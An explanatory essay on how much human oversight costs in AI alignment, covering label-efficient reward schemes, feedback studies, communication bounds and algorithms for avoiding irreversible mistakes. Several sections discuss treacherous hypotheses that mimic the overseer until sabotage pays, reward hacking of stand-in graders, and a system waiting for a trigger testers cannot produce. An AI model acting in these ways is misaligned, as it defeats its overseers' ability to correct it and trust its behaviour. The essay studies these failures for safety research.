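Suppose a behaviour earns R = 0.8, the overseer would give it A = 0.6, and the overseer judges one trial in a hundred. On 99 trials the system gets 0.8. On the other it gets 0.8 − 0.2/0.01, or −19.2. The average is 0.6, as it should be, but the rewards now fluctuate wildly. The variance of the correction is

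(A − R)² × (1 − p)/p,

which is close to (A − R)²/p when p is small. Here it is 3.96, and consulting the overseer a tenth as often would raise it to about 40. A reward of −19.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 can also upset a training run. Limiting the size of such rewards would calm the training but bring back some of the bias.

Much of this noise averages out over many trials. If g is the root-mean-square gap between A and R, the corrections leave an error of about g/√q in the average reward over all T trials. This error depends on the number of labels, q, and hardly at all on T, so the scheme is consistent with the random-query theorem. With g = 0.2, 400 labels would estimate the average reward of one fixed behaviour to within about 0.01. Training needs many more labels because it has to compare many behaviours, which change as the system learns.

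Developers therefore want to reduce the gap g. In Christiano's more sophisticated version, they train a model to predict A from all available information, including R. The system gets the prediction A′ on every trial, plus a correction of (A − A′)/p on judged trials. Christiano suggested setting p roughly equal to the predictor's typical error, so that a typical correction is about 1, no larger than the rewards.

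But this rule is expensive when a label costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary decision. With a typical prediction error of 0.05, the overseer would need to label 5% of trials, for an overhead of 5,000%. To keep the overhead at 10%, the overseer could label only one trial in 10,000, which under this rule requires a typical error of 0.0001. Developers could accept noisier rewards instead. If they tolerate a variance of about 1, they can set p to the square of the error, which is 0.25% for an error of 0.05, and the overhead is 250%. The overhead is multiplicative as long as p stays fixed. It becomes additive only if the overseer judges a shrinking fraction of trials as training gets longer, either because the predictor keeps improving or because more trials average out the noise.

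A result about automated judges gives some reason to doubt that the predictor will be good enough. According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), earlier work showed that if a judge is only as accurate as the model it judges, correcting its bias can at most halve the number of true labels needed. That work was about measuring a model's performance, which is easier than training it. A similar limit may apply to Christiano's scheme, because A′ is likely to be about as capable as the system in training, while the overseer has more time and AI assistants. A large saving requires people's judgements to be much easier to predict than the task is to perform.

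### Choosing which examples to label

Random sampling wastes labels on easy cases. Christiano expected that developers could use far fewer labels by choosing important examples, generating new ones, or asking the overseer more general questions that would quickly reduce uncertainty about A.

Theory supports this for favourable data. Castro, Hellström and van Erven, in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, devised forecasters that use far fewer labels than standard methods on such data and still get the best possible regret in the worst case. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, proved a stronger result for a learner that imitates an overseer whose labels are noisy. Their algorithm tracks which models of the overseer fit the labels so far, and asks for a label only when those models disagree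 enough to change which action looks best. If the overseer always favours the best action by a clear margin, both the number of labels and the *total* regret stay almost constant as T grows. This is a considerable improvement on asking at random, which leaves a steady error rate of d.

But the number of labels now depends on the eluder dimension as well as ln N. The eluder dimension is roughly the number of situations in a row that a learner can get wrong even after fitting all the earlier ones. Suppose a million policies follow the same rule, except that each departs from it in one situation of its own. A label on one of these situations gives no information about the others, so the learner may have to check all million, although ln N is only about 14. Sekhari and colleagues proved that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Random asking avoids the extra labels only because it tolerates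 errors on rare exceptions.

The largest savings reported for language models come from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this common method, judges choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains against the reward model. The standard version collects all its comparisons on the original model's answers before training. The new version updates both models after every 64 comparisons. It generates 16 answers to each prompt, and judges compare the pair on which 100 slightly different reward predictors disagree most.

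With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the new version matched the standard one trained on 200,000. Part of the gain came from the continual updates, which helped considerably even when the learner chose pairs at random. The new version needs about 32 extra answers per comparison, which adds little expense if a human comparison costs as much as 1,000 answers. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extends the standard method's curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times beyond the data. The human judge was simulated by a reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Both versions use human feedback, so the tenfold saving makes an aligned method cheaper but doesn't show how it compares with a benchmark that uses no overseer.

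### Feedback in words

Another way to reduce the number of labels needed is to get more information from each one. A score from 1 to 100 contains at most about seven bits, while a page of criticism can explain what is wrong and why. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested how much this helps on two tasks that have no automatic check. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for proposed alignment research projects. Stronger Claude models acted as the expert and wrote detailed feedback before giving a score.

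Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans, on a 100-point scale. But the expert had to judge every output, on the order of 100,000 judgements. Ye and Benton used these gains as the ceiling and measured what share of them could be recovered by methods that needed fewer expert judgements. In these methods, a copy of the small model acts as a stand-in for the expert. The system trains against the stand-in for a while. Then the expert judges some fresh outputs, Ye and Benton update the stand-in with this feedback, and training resumes.

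| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in without expert feedback | 8% of the gain | 39% |
| Expert feedback in the stand-in's instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Expert feedback used to retrain the stand-in | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

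For Haiku 4.5, putting the feedback in the instructions was no better than leaving it out. Retraining the stand-in worked for both models, and the expert's written criticism was essential. On the story task, a stand-in that learned only from scores became unreliable. Within 200 training steps, the system was finding stories that the stand-in rated highly and the expert didn't. A stand-in that learned only from the written criticism did as well as one that also learned from the expert's scores.

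Ye and Benton tried selecting the outputs on which the stand-in's own grades varied most, or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither produced a better stand-in than random selection. This doesn't contradict Asghari and colleagues, who selected thousands of comparisons for training, whereas Ye and Benton selected a handful of examples to help write instructions. The differing results suggest that the benefit of selection depends on the method.

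Even with a tenfold saving, the expert judges about one output for every ten in the original run. If a judgement costs as much as an output, the overhead is about 10%. If it costs 1,000 times as much, the judgements cost 100 times as much as generating the outputs. The retraining schedule also adds a fixed number of judgements every few hundred steps, so the total grows with the length of training and the overhead is multiplicative. Longer runs might need feedback less often as the stand-in improves, but there is little sign of this in the story task, where later rounds were unstable. The evidence comes from only two tasks, with one or two runs per method and a language model as the expert.

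The stand-in has the same role as Christiano's predictor A′, and its failures show why the correction term matters. A predictor that is accurate on the system's current outputs can become inaccurate because training the system against it favors outputs that exploit its errors. Christiano's corrections would still keep the average reward right, but the gap g would widen, which would increase either the noise or the number of labels needed.

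### Preferences and tasks

All these schemes assume that the labels have to supply only part of what the system learns. Christiano argued that developers can keep using all their other training data as "unlabelled" data, from which the system still learns about the world. The expensive labels then have to cover only the complexity that satisfying people's preferences adds to the task. In the formula for q, ln N measures the size of the set of policies that remain after training on the cheap data. These policies are all competent and differ mainly in what they aim for. If preferences are no more complex for a large system than for a small one, the number of labels needed stays fixed as systems grow.

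Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, provide some evidence on how much a pretrained model still has to learn. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a given score. Nobody can compute this length exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper bound. They tested mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following on three open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some of these tasks, programs as small as 151 kilobytes, or 1.2 million bits, adapted a model to perform well. Models with only pretraining could reach the same performance, but typically needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. Post-training reduced the program length needed by several orders of magnitude.

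This is small compared with a whole model, but much larger than the 100 bits in the worked example. With N = 2^1,200,000 and d = 0.01, Hedge's formula gives 4.2 billion labels, or 120 million if some policy always agrees with the overseer. In practice, far fewer can be enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a pretrained model learned to follow instructions well from 1,000 written examples. A written answer conveys much more than a yes or no, and gradient descent on a pretrained network doesn't face the worst-case opponent that the theory allows. So the bound poorly predicts the actual number of labels, though it may still show how that number depends on d and N.

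The measurements only partly support Christiano's claim. They show that pretraining makes some tasks easy to learn, but the programs contain task skill as well as any information about preferences, and the unaligned benchmark needs that skill too. The complexity of preferences also may not stay fixed. Overseers of a system that can only write stories don't have to decide when it may spend its owner's money or copy itself to another machine, but they have to form preferences about new kinds of action as systems gain new abilities. Christiano admitted that he could not state rigorously what it means for the gap between A and R to be easy to learn.

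### A lower limit on communication

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how the resources needed for alignment grow with the number of things people care about. In its model, a group of people and AI systems, all rational and with unlimited computing power, start with different beliefs about the state of the world. For each of several objectives, they take turns announcing how well they expect things to go. Each announcement lets the others rule out some states, and the exchange ends when, with high probability, any two members' expectations differ by no more than a tolerance ε on every objective.

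Let M be the number of objectives and G the number of members. Nayebi proved that there are cases in which any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M × G² × log(1/ε)

bits. For one person, one AI system, 100 objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, this is about 2,700 bits, ignoring the constant factor. Ten times as many objectives need ten times as many bits, and twice as many members need four times as many. Nayebi later remarked that the dependence on G matters less in practice, because people mainly need AI systems to agree with them, and hardly need the systems to agree with each other.

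This first bound is compatible with additive overhead. It doesn't depend on the amount of training or the difficulty of the task, so the overhead is fixed for a fixed list of objectives, and 2,700 bits is very little. The bound becomes a problem if the list grows with the world the system acts in. In the extreme, people might have a separate objective for every distinguishable state, and fifty yes-or-no features can distinguish 2^50 states, about a quadrillion.

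Nayebi's other bounds depend on the number of states, S, even when the list is short. One covers exchanges in which each bit changes the members' beliefs only moderately and they first reconcile their initial beliefs. It is of the order

M × G² × (S × ν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart those beliefs are. Another applies to members with limited computing power, who learn by drawing samples. If their disagreement concerns only a very rare state, they may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with S before they can find it. Nayebi concludes that in large state spaces "reward hacking" is inevitable somewhere, meaning that a system earns high rewards in ways its overseers did not intend. The paper recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety.

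These are all worst cases. Nayebi proved that objectives and beliefs this hard exist, but not that human values are among them. Competitiveness also depends on whether ordinary training would supply the bits anyway. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that human values might be very complex yet almost entirely deducible from pretraining data, so that overseers would only have to supply a pointer to the right part of what the model had learned. Nayebi replied that constructing the pointer means resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining, and that the bound applies "regardless of where the bits are paid". The reader agreed, but pointed out that 30 trillion tokens of text contain around 10^15 bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

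Nayebi is right about the total, but the reader is right about the overhead, because training an unaligned model requires the same pretraining. Learning about human values during pretraining therefore adds no extra compute or data. The overhead is the compute and data needed for the pointer. A model that has read about human values has also read about many others, and the pointer determines which ones it acts on. If a few thousand labels can do that, Christiano's hope is reasonable. The kilobyte measurements by Vergara-Browne and colleagues are encouraging, but their tasks had clear right answers or established scores, and nobody has a comparable measurement for the full range of what people want from an AI system.

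### Regret that falls due after training

Even if a developer correctly estimates how many labels training requires, more may be needed after training ends. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing participant in debates about alignment, raised this problem with Christiano. If the system's regret at the end of training is 1,000 below the proven limit, it could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating the bound. No developer can expect to provoke every permitted mistake during training, so the bound will always leave room for some mistakes afterwards.

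Christiano replied that the bound still guarantees good average performance on any sequence of questions, which was what he wanted from it. A system might fail 1,000 times in a row, but it would then have to succeed on the next attempt, and 1,001 attempts would probably be a tiny fraction of its training. The guarantee helps when someone can repeat a question and correct the wrong answers. The worked example allows much more regret, since an average of 0.01 over a billion decisions adds up to 10 million.

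Dai was more worried about when the system would incur the rest of the regret. After deployment, the world may change so that the system performs badly until it gets new labels. By then, AI systems may think much faster than people can give feedback. The developers would then have to either let the system wait and fall behind its competitors, or let it carry on with too little feedback to be safe.

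Christiano agreed that this could happen. He said that any machine-learning system may need new data when the world changes, but an unaligned system can get the data from the world itself. As an invented example, suppose a change requires another 347,000 examples. Overseers who supply 10,000 labels a day need five weeks. An unaligned system that makes ten million decisions a day and learns from their results gets as many examples in 50 minutes, though each may teach it less than a demonstration would. The aligned system needs another five weeks of labeling for every further change, so a label requirement that was additive during training keeps recurring in a changing world.

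Christiano was fairly optimistic that developers could avoid this. He and Dai were discussing iterated amplification, his proposal to train AI systems by having people, helped by earlier systems, break hard questions into easier ones. If the process always ended in very simple questions, a system might learn enough about how people answer them to remain reliable in any situation, and would not need people again. Christiano thought that if iterated amplification worked at all, there was a more than 50% chance that the human part could be reduced to such simple questions or removed altogether. Failing that, he suggested training on a wider range of situations that might arise, and giving people abstract tasks that do not depend on the details most likely to change. He expected this to be good enough, but had no formal guarantee.

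## When one mistake cannot be undone

The low-stakes argument works only if no single decision can lose more than a small amount ρ. Some decisions can lose far more. A driverless car, for example, can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well for the rest of the year. If one decision can destroy the whole value of the future, ρ equals that value, and a bound of order ρk√T on the total loss guarantees nothing because it is larger than the most that could be lost.

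### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call Heaven or Hell. A learner first chooses between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no way to tell beforehand which is which. It can't try both, so no algorithm can do better than guess.

The usual definition of regret does not capture this failure, because it compares policies only on the situations the learner met. In Hell every action is equally bad, so from the second decision onwards the learner does as well as any policy could. If rewards are 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, its regret over a million decisions is at most 1, or 0.000001 per decision, but a policy that chose correctly at the start would have earned 999,999 more.

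Small risks spread over many decisions cause the same trouble. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give each decision a probability of avoiding catastrophe and multiply these probabilities to get the chance of surviving the whole run. Suppose a learner adds 0.0001 to the risk at every decision, which would count as an excellent average regret in the earlier sections. It has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 decisions and about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 100,000. Longer training doesn't help if the average falls at the usual rate of 1/√T, because the total then grows as √T. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the *total* extra risk to fall towards zero as T grows, so a learner that expects a longer run has to be more careful from the start.

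A theorist can avoid the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, for instance because someone resets the environment after each attempt, but this is the low-stakes assumption again. Another option is to give the learner a policy already known to be safe, if one is available. Otherwise the learner must ask for help. Asking at random, as in the random-query theorem, isn't enough, because the learner can still make errors on the decisions nobody labels. It has to ask *before* a dangerous decision, which requires recognising that it might be wrong.

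Even then there is no general guarantee. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that any learner whose number of queries grows more slowly than T is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its overseer would never cause one. Every positive result below therefore depends on some assumption about how the overseer behaves.

### An imitator that acts only on agreement

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, assume that the learner can list the possible policies of its overseer. Each item on the list is a hypothesis, which gives the probability of every action in every situation. The hypotheses start with prior weights that add up to 1. In this section, p is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The environment never resets, and the learner starts with no demonstrations. At each decision it does the following:

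1. Rank the hypotheses by their current weights.
2. Go down the ranking and keep each hypothesis whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those above it. These are the hypotheses the learner takes seriously.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 when the hypotheses disagree. With the remaining probability, ask the overseer to choose the action. Then multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the overseer's choice, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

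Suppose three hypotheses assign braking the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and swerving 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The imitator brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If a fourth plausible hypothesis is that this overseer never swerves, the imitator won't swerve on its own and asks with probability 0.4.

As long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than the overseer would. The total probability of an action, including the times when the overseer chooses it, is at most the overseer's own probability multiplied by (1 + the probability of asking). These factors multiply over a long run, so the imitator has to ask less and less for the whole run to resemble the overseer's. Cohen and colleagues proved that an event that is extremely unlikely with the overseer in charge stays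 unlikely with the imitator in charge, though their upper bound on its probability is loose. They also showed that the true hypothesis stays in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − α/p, so α has to be well below p.

Their bound on asking, with K available actions, is

expected sum over all decisions of (probability of asking)³ ≤ K × (24/p + 12) / α³.

This bound limits the sum of the cubes of the query probabilities, so the number of queries can still grow without limit. For example, if the probability of asking at decision t were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, while the expected number of queries would grow as 2√T. But the expected number of queries must grow more slowly than the number of decisions. If B is the bound's right-hand side, a standard inequality shows that the expected number of queries in T decisions is at most B^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

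That is less than T only when T exceeds B. With two actions, p = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, which keeps the true hypothesis in the set with 99% probability, B is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. Until the learner has made nearly five quadrillion decisions, it could ask every time without contradicting the theorem. Because α must be smaller than p, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/p. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved.

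Their simulation went much better. In it, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients and describes each recommendation by four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. The agent chooses each feature for each client at random, with a fixed probability of a third, two thirds or one, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, hypotheses. A client quits when the recommendations become clearly inconsistent with the right probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client needs a recommendation in only three eighths of the steps, and the imitator asked in about 4% of those. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the theorem's B for this example is around 10⁵⁰.

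In one run, for example, the agent would have given a client a certain combination of features with probability 0.22 after 1,000 steps. The cautious imitator would choose it on its own with probability only 0.11, because another hypothesis was still plausible. The imitator needed so few questions because most of these hypotheses soon make visibly wrong predictions. The guarantee also requires the true policy to be on the list. This is easy to arrange for an imaginary travel agent, but no program on a list is likely to match a real person exactly.

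### When every hypothesis fits until it matters

Cohen presented this work online as a *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the problem that training may select a system that performs well in training but pursues aims of its own. A hypothesis is a program, and a complicated enough program could contain an agent with goals. Such an agent could predict the overseer correctly to keep its weight high, then predict wrongly when acting on the prediction would serve its goals. Participants in the discussion call these hypotheses treacherous. The imitator is supposed to catch them by asking the overseer whenever a plausible hypothesis disagrees.

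Christiano replied with an example in which this takes a great many questions. There are N hypotheses with equal weight, one of them true, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On each decision, the same action is best under N − 1 hypotheses and catastrophic under the remaining one, which is a different hypothesis each time. The action is therefore catastrophic only on the decision where the remaining hypothesis is the true one. The learner can't tell which decision that is, so it has to ask a question on all N.

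Since p is 1/N, the number of queries grows as 1/p. If every query eliminated half of the hypotheses, log₂(1/p) queries would identify the true one. For 1,024 hypotheses, that would mean ten queries instead of 1,024. The majority-vote learner from the previous section would usually make only one mistake here and have very low regret, but that one mistake would be the catastrophe.

Christiano thought that the prior weight p of the correct hypothesis about a human might be less than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, so needing a number of queries proportional to 1/p would be hopeless. Cohen agreed that the number can't scale better than this in the worst case, but found the example far-fetched. At the start, many hypotheses disagree about ordinary things, so a few answers eliminate most of them. The surviving hypotheses might err one at a time only later, when all of them are competent. The number of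 further queries then depends on the ratio of the treacherous hypotheses' weight to the true hypothesis's weight.

Cohen and Christiano disagreed about that ratio. Cohen guessed that treacherous hypotheses are longer programs than honest ones, because they have to compute the truth and also determine when to depart from it. Removing the code for departing from it should leave a shorter, honest program. Christiano answered that part of a program can take longer to write down than the whole, since a short treacherous program may generate and run a longer one that honestly simulates a human. If hypotheses are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the honest one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Each additional bit halves a hypothesis's prior weight, so those 100 bits would make the honest one's weight 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller.

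Cohen was also optimistic because many treacherous hypotheses are likely to share the same best moments for sabotage, and if they err on the same decision, one query exposes them all. They could exhaust the overseer by erring on different decisions, but no single hypothesis gains from helping to do that. Christiano was not convinced. He argued that if an overseer will answer a billion questions and there are a billion competent treacherous hypotheses, they should be able to do at least as much harm as the billionth-best opportunity for sabotage allows.

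### Kosoy's algorithm

The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy proposed an algorithm that replaces 1/p with something smaller. For simplicity, there are two actions, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis recommends one of them with certainty. The designer has to know p, now a lower limit on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, and e, an upper limit on the combined prior weight of all harmful hypotheses. The designer discards every hypothesis with a weight below p. At each decision, w₀ and w₁ are the combined prior weights of the hypotheses that have not yet been wrong and that recommend 0 and 1, respectively.

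1. If w₀ exceeds w₁ by more than e, or if no hypothesis recommends 1, output 0.
2. If w₁ exceeds w₀ by more than e, or if no hypothesis recommends 0, output 1.
3. Otherwise, ask the overseer and discard the hypotheses that were wrong.

Harmful hypotheses have a combined weight of at most e, so whenever the algorithm acts on a majority larger than e, the harmless hypotheses alone would have favoured the same action. Kosoy assumes that following the harmless hypotheses is safe, and that asking is always safe.

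To count the queries, note that the algorithm asks only when the two sides are nearly equal. While the total remaining weight is much larger than e, each answer therefore eliminates about half of it, and after about log₂(1/e) answers the total is down to roughly e. From then on each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, which weighs at least p, so there can be at most about e/p more. The total is of order

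log(1/e) + e/p.

In Christiano's example nearly all the weight is harmful, so e is close to 1 and the formula gives back 1/p. It gives a much smaller number when harmful hypotheses are rare to begin with. Suppose e is 2^−20, about one in a million, and a label again costs as much as 1,000 ordinary decisions:

| Weight of true hypothesis, p | e/p | Queries, at most about | Overhead at T = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
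| 2^−25 | 32 | 52 | 0.005% |
| 2^−30 | 1,024 | 1,044 | 0.1% |
| 2^−40 | 1 million | 1 million | 105% |
| 2^−120 | 10³⁰ | every decision | 100,000% |

T doesn't appear in the formula, so the overhead is additive, but the fixed amount can be anything from trivial to impossible.

Christiano accepted that this settles the number of queries for an ideal learner and a human who always acts the same way in the same situation. For humans who act partly at random, he expected on the order of (e/p)² queries, because a harmful hypothesis could then shift probabilities slightly instead of making an outright error. With e/p at 1,024, that would be about a million queries instead of a thousand. Cohen was less sure that the result extends so easily to random behaviour, because probabilities can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum.

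Christiano worried mainly that e/p might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and he gave this a significant probability. In the harmful hypotheses Kosoy had in mind, the data come from a simulated world whose operators control what comes next. She first replied that e/p shouldn't be large unless the laws of physics are much shorter to state within such a hypothesis. If they are, she argued, we almost certainly do live in a simulation and have bigger problems than AI.

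She later withdrew this argument, noting "I was wrong". A hypothesis has to describe both the laws of the world and where in that world the learner's data come from. A simulation hypothesis can save many bits on the second part, because the simulation's operators would choose to simulate exactly the moments when a wrong prediction matters most. Harmful hypotheses can therefore be much shorter than the true hypothesis even if the world isn't a simulation. Kosoy proposed changing the prior weights so that a hypothesis gains nothing by saving bits on the second part. Christiano found this approach frightening because any remaining flaw in the weights might be open to attack. Kosoy thought most flaws would affect harmful and true hypotheses alike, leaving e/p about the same.

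The extra computation may be a larger overhead than the extra labels. Christiano pointed out that training a neural network resembles a search for the single most probable hypothesis, and that efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Kosoy's algorithm has to run all the serious candidates, which would multiply the compute needed for every decision by about e/p, and this overhead never goes away. In the table's second row, the labels add only 0.1%, but each answer would take about a thousand times as much compute as the benchmark's, far more than the factor of two that Christiano thought society might be able to tolerate.

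Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm needn't run every hypothesis but can probably consider several, since a treacherous hypothesis is itself an efficient program that tracks both the truth and its own false prediction. She suggested training a varied population of networks, among other ideas, but said she was far from a solution. Christiano doubted that the comparison helps, because a treacherous program only has to consider a few possibilities, while the learner has to consider a range broad enough to include the truth.

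He also questioned whether asking is always safe. If every aligned system stops to ask at the same time, the systems that don't ask will keep acting while the others wait. Kosoy would avoid this by starting with a single AI project to work out how the world should organise itself.

### Relying on similar situations

In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues drop the prior weights and assume instead that the overseer's advice carries over to similar situations. Each situation is a point in n-dimensional space, where each dimension could be a measurement such as the size of a spot on an X-ray. If the overseer's action in one situation is copied in another, the risk exceeds that of the overseer's own action in the second situation by at most L times the distance between the two situations, for some fixed L.

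A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually call for the same treatment. If the danger jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails when spots are encoded by size, and the method needs an encoding that places the two cases far apart. The learner can work without the encoding or L, but it needs an exact measure of how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

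Their learner works like this:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm, trained on randomly chosen queries, proposes an action.
2. If the overseer has already chosen that action in a stored situation within distance h of the present one, the learner takes it.
3. Otherwise the learner asks, does what the overseer would do, and stores the situation with the answer.

The total extra risk is at most the number of errors the proposing algorithm makes times the most risk each error can add. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) errors over the whole run. The learner carries out a wrong proposal only if the overseer has approved the same action nearby, so each error adds at most L × h to the risk. Plaut and colleagues set h to T^(−1/(n+1)), which limits the total extra risk to about L × T^(−1/(2n+2)). This limit falls to zero as T grows, as the problem requires.

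They then show that any learner with so little total risk also earns nearly as much reward as its overseer in environments with permanent consequences. Here they use the demanding kind of regret, which runs the overseer and the learner separately from the same starting point, so a learner that ends up in Hell while its overseer reaches Heaven has a regret of T − 1. A wrong turn can cost at most the rewards of the whole run, so this regret is at most about T times the total risk. Regret and queries are then both of order

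T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

which is sublinear for every n. The proof also requires that the overseer's policy belong to a known class simple enough to learn when errors are harmless. The similarity assumption is equally necessary, since without it no learner can avoid catastrophe with few queries even when the class is simple.

For a billion decisions, and again without constants, the formula gives:

| Dimensions n | Queries at T = 10⁹ | Share of all decisions |
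|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 million | 0.56% |
| 2 | 32 million | 3.2% |
| 10 | 390 million | 39% |
| 100 | 902 million | 90% |

The shares also equal T^(−1/(2n+2)), the factor that multiplies L in the total risk. With ten dimensions, the learner asks on 39% of its decisions and still has a risk bound of 0.39L, which is a very weak guarantee.

Sublinear overhead can therefore be too large to be practical at any realistic scale. If a label takes as many resources as 1,000 decisions, the overhead for n = 1 is about 560% at a billion decisions and drops to 10% at 10¹⁶. For n = 10, it reaches 10% only at 10⁸⁸ decisions. This is because the learner may have to ask for a label in every small region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. Covering a line of length 1 takes ten intervals of length 0.1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube of side 1 takes ten billion cubes of that width. The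 constants increase the overhead further because they include the width of the region the learner visits, raised to the power n.

Plaut and colleagues don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They expect that earlier demonstrations would greatly reduce the number of queries, since the learner would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. An encoding with only a few dimensions would help even more, if someone could find one in which similar situations require similar actions.

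### Abstaining with two calls to a learner

Christiano's objection about the compute needed at run time applies to any method that keeps track of many hypotheses. A classification scheme that Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2020 avoids this. *Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes it for a classifier that may answer "I don't know". The classifier has a sample of correctly labelled examples and an ordinary learner, which takes labelled examples and returns the rule from some class that fits them best. For each new input, the classifier calls the learner twice to look for two rules that fit the sample but disagree about the input. With yes-or-no labels, it can add the input to the sample once as a "yes" and once as a "no", and check whether the learner can fit both versions perfectly. If it can, the classifier abstains. If only one label fits, the classifier gives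 that label as its answer.

If the true rule is in the class, it fits the sample too, so any answer the classifier gives must match it, even if an opponent chose the input. If the sample is also large compared with the complexity of the class, the classifier rarely abstains on inputs like those in the sample. But nothing limits how often it abstains on unfamiliar inputs, so if the world changes, it may pass every decision to the overseer. In Christiano's example, it would still consult the overseer on all N decisions, because the remaining hypotheses never all agree. The scheme takes less computation than consulting every hypothesis, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

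Each of the two calls is a complete training run, and every test input needs its own pair. If training takes as much compute as running the system a billion times, one answer takes as much as two billion ordinary ones. Developers could instead adjust the trained network slightly towards each label, but they would lose the guarantee, because a short search could miss a disagreeing rule. Large networks can also usually learn one arbitrary extra label without disturbing the rest of what they fit, so a literal version of the test would abstain on nearly every input. Kosoy suggests a softer test, which trains a network to make the opposite prediction and measures how much longer the training takes or how much larger the weights become. This would still add training to each prediction, and nobody has proved that it is safe.

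### Finding failures before deployment

Developers could avoid asking during use if they found every dangerous failure in advance. Christiano thought the difficulty of finding them all was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with present-day methods might prove impossible.

The simplest way to bound how often a system fails is to test it on random samples of the inputs it will meet. If it fails on a fraction r of those inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in m independent tests is (1 − r)^m. This falls to 5% when m is about 3/r, so ruling out a failure rate of r or higher with 95% confidence takes about 3/r tests without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, that is three million tests. If one test fails, the developer needs about 4.7/r tests in total to reach the same conclusion. After any retraining, testing has to start again with fresh samples.

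If errors are irreversible, r must be much smaller than 1/T. Suppose a system will make a billion decisions and its developers accept a 1% chance that any of them is catastrophic. Then r must be about 10^−11, and testing takes 300 billion samples, which is 300 times the number of decisions the system will make in use. This factor is the same for any T, so the overhead is multiplicative. Someone or something also has to check each test output and recognise any that is catastrophic.

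Kosoy made a similar estimate for testing in simulated worlds. To reduce the chance of failure over some period to about 1/m, developers would run the system for that long in m different worlds. She said this would take prohibitive resources, but at least not exponentially many. Hubinger objected that a treacherous system could wait for a signal the testers can't produce, such as the factors of a particular huge number. Random tests only limit how often a system fails under test conditions, so they can't rule out this failure. Kosoy replied that if the simulated worlds and the real one come from the same distribution, a system can't tell them apart. Hubinger doubted that any competitive system could be trained that way, since almost any text from the internet reveals how far the world has developed.

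To need fewer than 3/r tests, developers must know more about the system than they can learn from random samples. Adversarial training uses a second system to search for inputs that cause failures, and then trains the first system on them. The search would have to find every *kind* of dangerous failure. Christiano gave an example in which the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. A year of searching then finds about 25 failures, and a thousand times as much computing power finds only ten more, while the rest may still occur once the system is in use. He thought the search might become easier if the adversary could see inside the network. Developers have measured the resources adversarial training requires for language models, but such measurements can't show that a search found every failure.

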